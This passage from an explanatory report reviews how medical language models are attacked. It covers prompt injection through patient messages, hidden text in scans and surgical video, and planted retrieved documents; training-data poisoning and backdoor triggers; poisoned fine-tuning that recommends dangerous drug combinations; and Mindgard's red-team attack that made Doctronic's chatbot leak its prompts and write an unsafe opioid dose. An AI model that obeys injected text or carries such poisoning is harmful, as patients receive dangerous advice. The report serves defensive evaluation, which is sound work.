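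The experiment is more useful as evidence about attackers who can supply text but can't control the screen. For example, a website selling a supplement could offer patients a prompt to paste into a chatbot, presented as a "better way to ask" and containing fake research. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a model may accept that research and recommend the product. The results are weaker evidence about the cardiologist's letter in the hospital's records, because a model may treat a retrieved document differently from the patient's own words.

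Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, compared several routes of attack on one medical application, a program that writes reports on hospital visits, including chest X-ray results for patients with suspected Covid-19. He used invented patient records and tried 20 attacks per route on each of five models. In its original design, the application built part of its prompt from data held in the user's browser, and a logged-in user who altered that data succeeded in 59% of attempts. Attacks through the free-text fields of the clinical record succeeded 42% of the time, and attacks through retrieved X-ray records 31% of the time. Kearns used different attacks for each route, so the differences in success rate may partly reflect which attacks he chose.

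Kearns removed the browser route by building the prompt on the server, where users can't alter the records or instructions that go into it. A hospital should do this, but it wouldn't stop the attack that Lee and colleagues describe, because their attacker changes the patient's question, which a chatbot has to accept from her browser.

### Instructions inside a scan

Hospitals also receive images from outside, sometimes on a disc from another clinic. An attacker who can alter one of these images can change what a vision-language model (a model that reads both images and text) receives, even without control over the doctor's screen. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether text in a medical image could make such a model overlook a cancer.

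They used 18 images, each showing a confirmed and clearly visible cancer. There were three each of liver CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images and stained tissue. They asked the models to describe each image and fill in a template, then tried to make them report that the organ was healthy by putting an instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. When the instruction was in an image, they made it large and clear, almost the same colour as the background, or very small. They repeated each combination three times.

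The paper's abstract gives the number of attacks as 594, but the counts for the four models add up to 509.

| Model | Attacks | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Published attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 81 | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 162 | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 162 | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 104 | 41% | 92% | 51% |

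Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in missed cancers, which excludes cancers the model would have missed anyway. (For Claude 3 Opus, the published figure is slightly smaller than the difference between the two rounded rates.) This definition can understate an attack's power. Out of 100 images, GPT-4o would miss 22 without the attack, leaving 78 that the attack could affect. The attack raised the number missed by 67, so if it never helped the model notice a cancer, it changed 67 of those 78 correct answers, or 86%.

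How well hidden text worked depended on the model. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making the text faint reduced the miss rate from 58% to 33%, still about twice its rate without an attack. For Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate fell from 69% to 14%, lower than without an attack, so the model probably couldn't read the text. An attacker who wants to fool both the doctor and the model may therefore have to accept a less effective attack. Instructions in a preceding image were generally less effective.

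Clusmann and colleagues also tried adding a sentence asking for ethical behaviour and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Neither measure significantly helped three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the added sentence reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

The experiment ran from June to September 2024, and the models it tested are now outdated. Even without an attack, they missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers and identified the organ correctly only 59% to 80% of the time. A hospital would have had good reason not to rely on them for diagnosis, however secure they were.

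The attack in the experiment would be easy to repeat, because an attacker can add the same line of text to thousands of scans without knowing where the tumours are. As with the browser attack, someone who can alter a scan might choose a more direct method, such as erasing the tumour, but a convincing erasure takes work on each image.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, including Clusmann, extended this work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026). In February 2026 they tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 short clips, with tasks such as detecting bleeding, finding polyps and noticing a sponge in the abdomen. False text on the screen throughout the clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and OpenAI's o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. Text in only the first frame still lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 71%. Gemini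 2.5 Pro was the most resistant of the four models, and its output sometimes included a warning that the text on the screen didn't fit the video.

In a smaller test with ten clips of bleeding, the researchers disguised the text as a reading from surgical equipment. This reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, as did an obvious overlay. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 93% with the disguised text and to 77% with the obvious overlay.

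The overlays displayed a false finding, for example that a detection system was active and had found no bleeding, but contained no commands. They resemble the fabricated laboratory tests in Omar and colleagues' vignettes more than a line telling the model what to write. A filter that looks for instructions might miss them, and a model that ignored all text on the screen would also ignore genuine readings that a surgeon needs.

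### Documents that the application fetches

An attacker who gets a false document into the hospital's records needs no access to anyone's browser or scans. *MPIB* (Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark; Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared this attack, called retrieved injection, with direct injection.

The benchmark has 9,697 items, but only 1,226 are attacks, of which 644 are direct and 582 are retrieved. Another 2,734 are ordinary medical questions, which show whether a defence makes a model refuse too often. The remaining 5,737 are borderline questions in which, for example, a symptom or key detail is unclear.

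Lee, Jang and Choi made the direct attacks by adding text to exam questions from MedQA. The text claimed urgency or medical authority, or used one of four other approaches. They built the attacks that use retrieved documents from PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. They turned each question into one about what clinicians should recommend, and placed a false document beside the real evidence. The false document might exaggerate a finding, hide a reason not to give a drug, or slightly increase a dose. Automated checks moved weak attacks into the borderline group. Two doctors examined 200 of the finished items and found that none of the severity labels needed changing.

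Every retrieved item already contains the false document. The benchmark therefore estimates only the second factor in this product:

P(harm) = P(document retrieved) × P(harm | document retrieved)

Lee, Jang and Choi tested whether ordinary search methods would find the false document, and it consistently appeared in the top three results. But each search covered only ten documents. An attacker targeting a hospital's collection of many thousands would have to write a document that ranks well for the intended patient's question.

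Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged each answer on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). An attack counts as successful if the answer scores at least 2, meaning it could mislead someone. The clinical harm event rate is the share of answers that score at least 3, meaning they could cause serious harm. Because the scores measure only how harmful an answer is, a model that made the same mistake without being influenced by the planted text would get the same score.

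The two rates can be very different. These results are for Qwen-2.5-32B without any added defence, on the benchmark's test set. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Direct injection | Retrieved injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked items | 67 | 64 |
| Score of 2 or more (attack success) | 53 (79.1%) | 38 (59.4%) |
| Score of 3 or more (clinical harm event) | 46 (68.7%) | 1 (1.6%) |
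| Score of exactly 2 | 7 | 37 |

Direct injection looks about 1.3 times as dangerous as retrieved injection when measured by attack success, and 44 times as dangerous when measured by clinical harm. Of the 38 successful retrieved attacks, 37 led to answers that might mislead someone but were not rated as seriously harmful.

In one of the paper's examples, a study found that home visits and phone calls helped tuberculosis patients keep taking their treatment. A false editor's note called these methods unreliable and said that clinicians should watch patients take their medicine instead, and a small model repeated that advice. The answer misrepresents the evidence but probably wouldn't injure anyone that day, whereas a wrong answer about a man who is barely conscious and breathing irregularly could kill him.

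That contrast also makes the comparison unfair. About 93% of the direct attacks concern emergencies, while about 94% of the attacks through retrieved documents concern guidelines and research evidence. Lee, Jang and Choi changed both the task and the way the attack reached the chatbot, so their results can't show that attacks through retrieved documents are less dangerous. A planted letter that doubled a patient's insulin dose might cause as much harm as an attack in her own message.

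A developer who tries only to lower the attack success rate could make a product more dangerous. For example, a defence that prevented 20 misleading answers about research but caused two new overdoses would lower the attack success rate while hurting more patients. *MPIB* contains cases in which the attack success rate and the rate of serious harm move in opposite directions. When MMed-Llama-3-8B, a medical model, was given an added instruction to put the developer's rules above retrieved text, the number of successful attacks out of 64 fell by six, but the number of serious ones rose by five. With so few attacks, that could be chance.

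The severity scores are unreliable because the judge gave an unreadable verdict on 27.2% of the attacked answers, and the main results count all of these as severe harm. The published percentages imply that 10 of the 46 severe direct results for Qwen-2.5-32B are unreadable verdicts. The problem is more extreme for Meditron 7B, an older medical model. The judge seems to have given a readable verdict on only eight of its 67 direct results, and rated seven of those eight as severe. Its clinical harm rate is 98.5% if the other 59 count as severe and 10.4% if they count as harmless.

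Even the readable verdicts depend heavily on which model is the judge. For direct attacks on Qwen-2.5-32B, the main judge rated 63% of answers as severely harmful, while two other judge models rated none of them that way. Two doctors who scored 300 responses agreed about severe harm 97.3% of the time, which suggests that people can apply the scale consistently. Lee, Jang and Choi acknowledge that this doesn't show that the automated judge agrees with the doctors.

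The 68.7% figure is not a patient's chance of serious harm from a direct attack. There is slightly stronger evidence for the broader pattern that retrieved attacks scored exactly 2 more often than direct ones. The gap ranged from 24.6 to 47.5 percentage points across three scoring methods, although all three used the same judge model.

### Tests on newer models

In July 2026, Lee, Jang and Choi ran the benchmark on GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Direct attacks still caused severe harm at high rates (62.7%, 70.1% and 73.1% respectively). All the doubts about the judge in the older results apply to these rates too. Retrieved attacks caused no severe harm in 64 attempts each on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true rate for each model could still be as high as about 5.6%, the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval.

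GPT-5.5's retrieved attack success rate was 40.6% (26 of 64), but the judge also classed 81.2% of the model's answers (52 of 64) as refusals, so at least 14 answers were counted as both refusals and successful attacks. A refusal could mislead a patient, for example by withholding sound advice, but an overlap this large makes it hard to tell how often the planted document had the effect the attacker intended.

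Kearns ran his tests in May and June 2026, partly on recent models. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 35% of the time through the browser, 35% through free-text fields and 30% through retrieved records. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 60%, 30% and 20%. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 attacks. An exact 95% confidence interval around 35% runs from about 15% to 59%.

His results are more worrying for attacks that alter a diagnosis. Across all five models, 23 of 30 attempts to change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis through a free-text field succeeded. Kearns then redesigned the application to limit the data and tools that each part could reach, and 22 of the 30 still succeeded. The new design stopped the model from misusing tools, but to write the report the model still had to read the clinical text, which contained the false diagnosis. The hospital's nurse has the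 same problem if the planted letter invents a medical reason for a higher dose.

Tests outside medicine suggest that newer models vary greatly in how well they resist attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, attacks succeeded in 41.9% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Resisting attacks reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the Claude model completed from 75.0% to 52.6%. On legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks succeeded about 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and about 10% against Claude Opus 4.6. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and at least once against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

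Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 33.8% of the time in *INFUSE* and 100% of the time in the study by Lee and colleagues. The attackers had different goals and put their text in different places, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

The measured success rate can also change with the definition of success. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same runs in two ways. The rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, and 1.2% when the agent also had to use it in the way the attacker intended. On the hospital's assistant, the first method would count every refill proposal made after the model had read the planted letter as a successful attack, including proposals for the correct drug and dose.

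None of the tests on 2026 models repeated Lee and colleagues' scenarios, so it is unknown whether a current flagship model would still recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman. The existing medical tests give the hospital enough reason to expect that some planted letters will change what its assistant proposes. To find out how often, the hospital would have to plant harmless letters in a test copy of its system and count the wrong drugs and doses that reach the nurse's queue.

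## Can the medical knowledge behind a model be corrupted?

The hospital would learn little from its planted letters about whether someone corrupted the model before the hospital bought it. In laboratories, researchers have corrupted models by tampering with their training data. Some added false documents to the pretraining text, from which a model first learns language. Others put bad answers into the smaller dataset that developers use to fine-tune a model.

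A hospital can't find the damage by inspecting the model it buys. Training makes small adjustments to billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can read through them to find the ones responsible for a false claim that thalidomide is safe. Suppliers of commercial models also seldom publish their training data, so the hospital mostly has to judge a model by its answers.

### False articles in the training text

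*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises an experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers altered the Pile, a large public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appear in the Pile more than 14 million times. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material in one of the three fields with them, and trained models on the result. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics, and also more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had left alone.

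Alber and colleagues then reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data and still found an effect, but accounts of its size differ. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%. The 7% is a total error rate, not an increase like the 4.8%, and neither account gives the error rate of a model trained on the unaltered Pile. Ordinary models also make medical mistakes, so the false text probably didn't cause all of the 7%.

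The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, as one would expect if few of the questions touch the false claims. If five questions in a 1,000-question benchmark concern the poisoned topic, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which looks like chance. Further training on instructions and changes to the prompt didn't repair the models.

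Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's output. Their software picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relationships between them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of verified links such as which drugs treat which diseases. According to the review, the software caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall), and 81.3% of its warnings were correct (its precision).

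The check's precision would be lower in a hospital where harmful statements are rare. If half the statements in the test were harmful, the published figures would imply that the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the safe ones. At that rate, if only one statement in 100 were harmful, about 4% of the warnings would be correct, and nurses might soon start ignoring them. Because the check looks for false medical relationships, it could also miss advice that is bad only for a particular patient, such as a recommendation for a scan she doesn't need.

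### Does a larger model need more poison?

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. If 0.001% of the training tokens must be false, the attacker needs 20 million false tokens, or 500 per article. The estimate assumes that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the training data.

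Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. For example, a hospital assistant might answer normally until a message contains the words "marmalade lighthouse", and then produce gibberish, as the model in their main experiment did.

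The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The models wrote normally without the trigger, but after it their output was so unpredictable that it far exceeded the researchers' threshold for noticeably degraded text.

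The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack on the larger model took no more documents. A developer therefore can't rely on a larger training set to dilute this kind of attack. As the training set includes more of the web, an attacker also has more places to put the same 250 documents.

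Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results don't show that 250 articles would make a large model give bad advice about vaccines. A made-up trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, so additional clean documents may do little to weaken what the model has learned about it. Accurate pages about vaccines work against a false claim about them, and a larger training set contains more of those pages. So the figure of 40,000 articles could be roughly right for false beliefs even though 250 documents are enough for a trigger.

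Souly and colleagues also studied only simple behaviours, and models much smaller than the current leading ones. They didn't test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives safety training before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to come across it. If it appears in a fraction q of ordinary messages, the chance that n randomly chosen test messages include it at least once is:

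P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A test with 100,000 messages has about a 0.01% chance of including a phrase that occurs in one message in a billion. Guessing the phrase is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and trying one every second would take 79 years.

Typing a phrase close to the trigger doesn't help either. Souly and colleagues also tried such phrases, and the models mostly behaved normally. A tester who typed "marmalade lightship" would see an ordinary reply and have no reason to keep looking.

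However, a very rare trigger is less useful to the attacker, who must get it into the model's input each time. Someone who wanted to harm many patients could choose a common trigger, such as a drug name or an age group, and wait for it to appear in ordinary records. That would make the attack more dangerous but also easier to find, because a careful tester would include the same drugs and age groups. The hospital should compare the model's answers across drugs and age groups, although this won't detect a trigger that is a secret phrase.

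### Bad medical advice without a trigger

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that need no special phrase. The study used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care patients in Boston, to test three tasks. For prevention, the model had to decide whether a patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, and the attacker wanted it to recommend against it. For treatment, the attacker wanted the model to prescribe ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. For diagnosis, the attacker wanted it to order unnecessary scans.

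In the prompt attack, the researchers added a malicious instruction to the developer's own prompt, where the user can't see it. In the fine-tuning attack, they trained models on the bad answers that this instruction produced. They used 1,000 notes for training and the other 200 for testing. They also fine-tuned models on normal answers to the same notes, which separates the effect of the poisoned answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. These are the results for GPT-4o.

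| Share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended it | No attack | Malicious prompt | Normal fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

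Fine-tuning on poisoned answers worked on all eight models in the main comparison, which included GPT-4, several versions of Llama and a medical model, PMC-Llama 13B. The poisoned models recommended the dangerous combination to between 60% and 95% of patients, compared with at most 5.5% for the same models after normal fine-tuning. Newer models were no safer, as Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

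The malicious prompt had much less effect on PMC-Llama, which prescribed the combination to only 11.4% of patients. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to follow instructions. Poisoned fine-tuning raised the share to 74.1%, so the model's resistance to the prompt did not protect it from corrupted training.

The prompt results provide little evidence about whether a patient or a letter could cause the same harm, because the attacker in this experiment writes part of the developer's instructions, which models learn to obey. A dishonest company selling a medical chatbot built on someone else's model could carry out this attack. Yang and colleagues recommend making all prompts visible to users, which would expose such a company but wouldn't reveal poisoned weights.

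Some of the advice was plainly dangerous, such as ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models also gave plausible reasons for their answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tell malicious answers from normal ones, its accuracy was below 1%. This figure is probably the share of malicious answers it recognised, because random guessing would score about 50% if both kinds were equally common.

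The poisoned versions of GPT-4o mostly kept their scores on medical exams. On MedQA, the model poisoned to prescribe the dangerous combination scored 80.2%, compared with 80.8% after normal fine-tuning. The model poisoned to recommend scans scored slightly higher than its normal counterpart. Poisoning for the vaccine task did lower accuracy on MedMCQA, another exam benchmark, from 73.6% to 69.9%, which is more than chance would easily explain. But a hospital that buys the poisoned model has no clean copy to compare it with, and 69.9% wouldn't look suspicious on its own. Even the three normally fine-tuned models differed by up to 6.1 points on PubMedQA.

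This attack needed a much larger share of poisoned data than the trigger attacks. The models' behaviour worsened as Yang and colleagues replaced more of the normal answers with bad ones, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% were bad. One likely reason is that the data contained both normal and bad answers to the same kinds of question, so the two conflicted. With a trigger, the model can learn both behaviours because it can give bad answers only when the trigger is present.

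The attack is also easier to find because it has no trigger. A model that recommended ibuprofen with warfarin to most patients would fail immediately if the hospital gave it 200 patient notes and had a pharmacist read its prescriptions. An exam benchmark misses this only because it doesn't test prescribing.

Such a test should involve the task the model will actually do. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements, for example that Berlin is the capital of France. They then asked the models about capitals directly, and also used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a city in a guessing game. After heavy training on the false statements, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on direct questions. In the game, however, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than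 those of models trained on true statements.

The opposite also happened with half as many false statements. The smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 rounds of the game, but in 26 of them it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. The experiment wasn't medical, but it suggests that before clearing a model, a hospital needs to check the refills the model proposes for pregnant patients as well as whether it correctly says that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) found that a false medical fact implanted in a model affects its answers to related questions, so the tests should cover related subjects too.

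### Who could plant the data

Anyone who can publish a web page might get text into a model's pretraining data. The review of clinical LLMs reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset that Alber and colleagues studied came from unmoderated web sources. NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work, gives the example of an invented study claiming that surgeons can safely open a skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such text in a page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but software gathering training data might collect it. The attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect the page, keep it after filtering, and use it to train a model that hospitals buy.

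Someone can also tamper with a finished model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, for which researchers edited an open model, GPT-J, to spread misinformation about chosen subjects. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how others might download it without knowing it had been altered. A hospital that installs a free medical model from an unfamiliar account takes this risk.

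In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about insiders. They reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on health systems. In one, an employee who can submit feedback on a clinical model's answers adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the few thousand that the hospital uses to adapt the model. In another, a group pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with scripted symptoms, and the software that writes up the visits adds those symptoms to records used to train later models. The group would spend between $20,000 and $200,000.

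Abtahi and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, however large the dataset. Most of the experiments behind this conclusion used standard laboratory datasets, not hospital systems, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that changing a model's usual medical advice without a trigger can take far more poisoned samples. Abtahi and colleagues' attack scenarios are hypothetical, and they report low confidence in the one with the scripted patients. Their estimate that an attack would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months also rests on expert judgement.

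Abtahi and colleagues make a stronger case that hospitals would struggle to notice corruption. If a model gives worse advice to one group of patients, staff may attribute it to the unequal care that group already receives. Finding a coordinated group of fake patients would require comparing many people's records, which privacy rules make difficult. They acknowledge that the main US and European privacy laws permit security monitoring, but hospitals must set up formal procedures for it, and many avoid the legal risk.

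### Screening and provenance

Whether people can screen the data themselves depends mainly on how much of it there is. If an insider puts 100 bad examples among the 5,000 the hospital uses to fine-tune its refill assistant, a pharmacist who reads 200 at random has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one, though she still has to recognise it as bad. The 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained 250 poisoned documents. If the other documents were of similar length, someone who read 1,000 at random would have about a 0.16% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Developers therefore have to screen pretraining data with software, and a filter that catches gibberish may let through a well-written false article.

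Screening works better before hospitals combine their data. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 records, with 250 of one hospital's records poisoned. Those records make up 0.025% of the combined data but 1.25% of that hospital's contribution. In federated learning, the hospitals keep their records and send only changes to a shared model. This protects patients' privacy, but the people who combine the changes can't inspect the records behind them.

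Checks on a finished model have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that rewording the input made attacks on GPT-4o much less successful, but the benefit largely disappeared when the attacker had also trained the model on reworded inputs. Poisoned models had somewhat larger weights, but this is hard to use as a warning sign without a clean model for comparison. *SCOUT* (2025) reports a defence against hidden triggers that lowered attack success rates on seven small chatbot models from 31–100% to 0–52%, reaching zero on only one.

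Provenance records show where each document or model came from, who changed it and when. They can include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. The hospital can use the supplier's fingerprint to check that nobody altered the model between release and installation. If the assistant later starts giving strange advice, the records can help the hospital find the training examples responsible, remove everything from that source and train again from an earlier version.

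A provenance record doesn't show that a document is true. An employee who enters false feedback under her own name leaves an accurate record, and a supplier can correctly fingerprint a model that it has unknowingly poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues point out that building the model in-house doesn't avoid the problem, because the hospital would probably start from someone else's model and its own staff could still alter the data.

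The hospital should get the refill assistant's model from a supplier it can hold responsible, verify the model file, and have a pharmacist review any fine-tuning data. It probably shouldn't spend most of its security budget on defending against poisoning. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, injected instructions are often the more pressing risk for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. Poisoning suits an attacker who has broad aims and can wait, such as a company that wants doctors everywhere to prescribe its drug. Someone who wants opioids this month gains little from a false article that might influence a model next year, and would more likely try to trick the chatbot directly.

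## What happened when outsiders attacked a live prescription service?

In January 2026, security researchers tricked a medical chatbot already in public use into writing a dangerous opioid dose in a note meant for a doctor. Mindgard, a London company that sells this kind of testing, describes the attack in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. The chatbot belongs to Doctronic, a New York startup whose software had just begun renewing prescriptions in Utah. The researchers obtained no drugs and didn't test the renewal software, so people have argued ever since about how much the attack on the chatbot shows about that software.

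### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under supervision while the government holds off enforcing particular rules. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024, under a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Under Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, Doctronic had 12 months in which the state would not penalise it for letting software do what the law reserves for licensed prescribers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, renewals began in December and cost patients $4 each. The state announced the program on 6 January in Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication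 Renewals* (2026), and said it hoped faster renewals would prevent missed doses.

Under the agreement, a patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If her answers fit the guidelines, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers her to a physician. It may not start a drug or change a dose, and it may renew only about 190 listed drugs. The list excludes controlled substances such as opioids, which the law restricts because people misuse them.

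The agreement reduced human review in steps. Physicians would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it had gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they would check a monthly sample of 5–10%. Fortune (2026) reported that the system needed no doctor, which was planned for later but was not true when the pilot began.

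The agreement's cybersecurity clause lists four protections: separate test and live systems, enough server capacity, proper management of equipment, and checks that nobody has altered the software. These mostly address conventional attacks, and the clause doesn't mention a patient who manipulates the model by talking to it. Under the safety plan, though, a second language model reviews every conversation, which might catch some of these attempts.

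### What the researchers achieved

Mindgard started work on 9 January, three days after the state's announcement, and found flaws the same day. The researchers used their own accounts on Doctronic's public chatbot, which gives free health information and can arrange a video visit with a doctor.

The chatbot disclosed nine system prompts, which contained about sixty pages of internal instructions. The researchers also invented announcements from health authorities, which the chatbot accepted as updates to its medical knowledge. It then repeated a false claim that regulators had suspended Covid-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal, and gave instructions for making it. Mindgard says it lacks the expertise to judge whether they would work. The chatbot's filter blocked some harmful conversations, but a fault in the website let the researchers reopen them.

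The opioid was OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone. After reading a false notice, the chatbot gave the standard starting dose as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, about three times the usual amount. It put this dose in a SOAP note, a summary in a format doctors use to record patient visits. Doctronic sends such notes to its physicians before video visits. The note presented the dose as an ordinary recommendation, so a doctor would have seen no sign that a patient had asked for too much.

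Mindgard also reports that Doctronic keeps the note and adds it to the model's instructions in the same user's later chats. The false dose could therefore reappear in a new chat without another attack, even if the user had deleted the original chat.

These results are all examples, and Mindgard doesn't report how many attempts failed, so they can't be used to calculate *s*, the attack success rate. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* that such targets were among the easiest he had ever broken. That suggests the attacks took few attempts, though Portnoy has a commercial interest because Mindgard sells testing.

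Mindgard says it sent its findings to Doctronic's support desk on 23 January, and an employee replied that she had forwarded them. Two days later, Mindgard received an automated message that the request was closed. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the problem remained and that it planned to publish, and the desk closed the request again. Mindgard published its report on 3 March. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-CEO, told Axios that the company welcomes responsible disclosure and does its own adversarial testing. In his published replies, he doesn't explain why the support desk closed the request or say whether the flaws have been fixed.

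### The company's reply

In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle mainly argued that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. He said the Utah software renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against outside databases, and sends anything unusual to a physician. He argued that a researcher might persuade the chatbot to say it will prescribe a forbidden drug, but that this can't change the code that enforces the drug list. The state's AI office agreed with the company, saying it had known about this kind of risk before the pilot and had designed the safeguards accordingly.

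This is a good argument if the software works as Pavelle describes. A program that rejects every drug outside a fixed list will reject OxyContin whatever the model writes about it, which is the reason for placing limits outside the model. An outside engineer could confirm that the software works this way by reading the code, but neither Doctronic nor the state has cited such a review.

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his company could neither confirm nor rule out that Doctronic ran a second version of the chatbot. There is little reason to doubt that a separate service exists, since the agreement treats renewals as distinct from everything else Doctronic offers, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a website built for them. It is much less clear how much the two services share. If they use the same model and similar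 instructions, the renewal chatbot may accept the same false guidance, even if the code around it blocks the worst consequences. Pavelle said it would reject such prompts, but outsiders have no other evidence that it would.

Garraghan and Pavelle agree that the underlying weakness affects language models in general, so they disagree mostly about the rest of the system used in Utah.

### Which claims hold up

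| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The public chatbot disclosed its instructions and accepted invented guidance | Mindgard published examples, and Doctronic accepts that such manipulation is possible |
| It wrote an unsafe opioid dose into a note for a physician | Mindgard published the note but didn't test whether a doctor would follow it |
| The false dose returns in the same user's later chats | Mindgard reports this, while Pavelle describes the effect as limited to one session |
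| The attack changes the advice that other users get | Mindgard doesn't claim this, and Pavelle denies it |
| The same attack works on Utah's renewal system | Mindgard didn't test that system |
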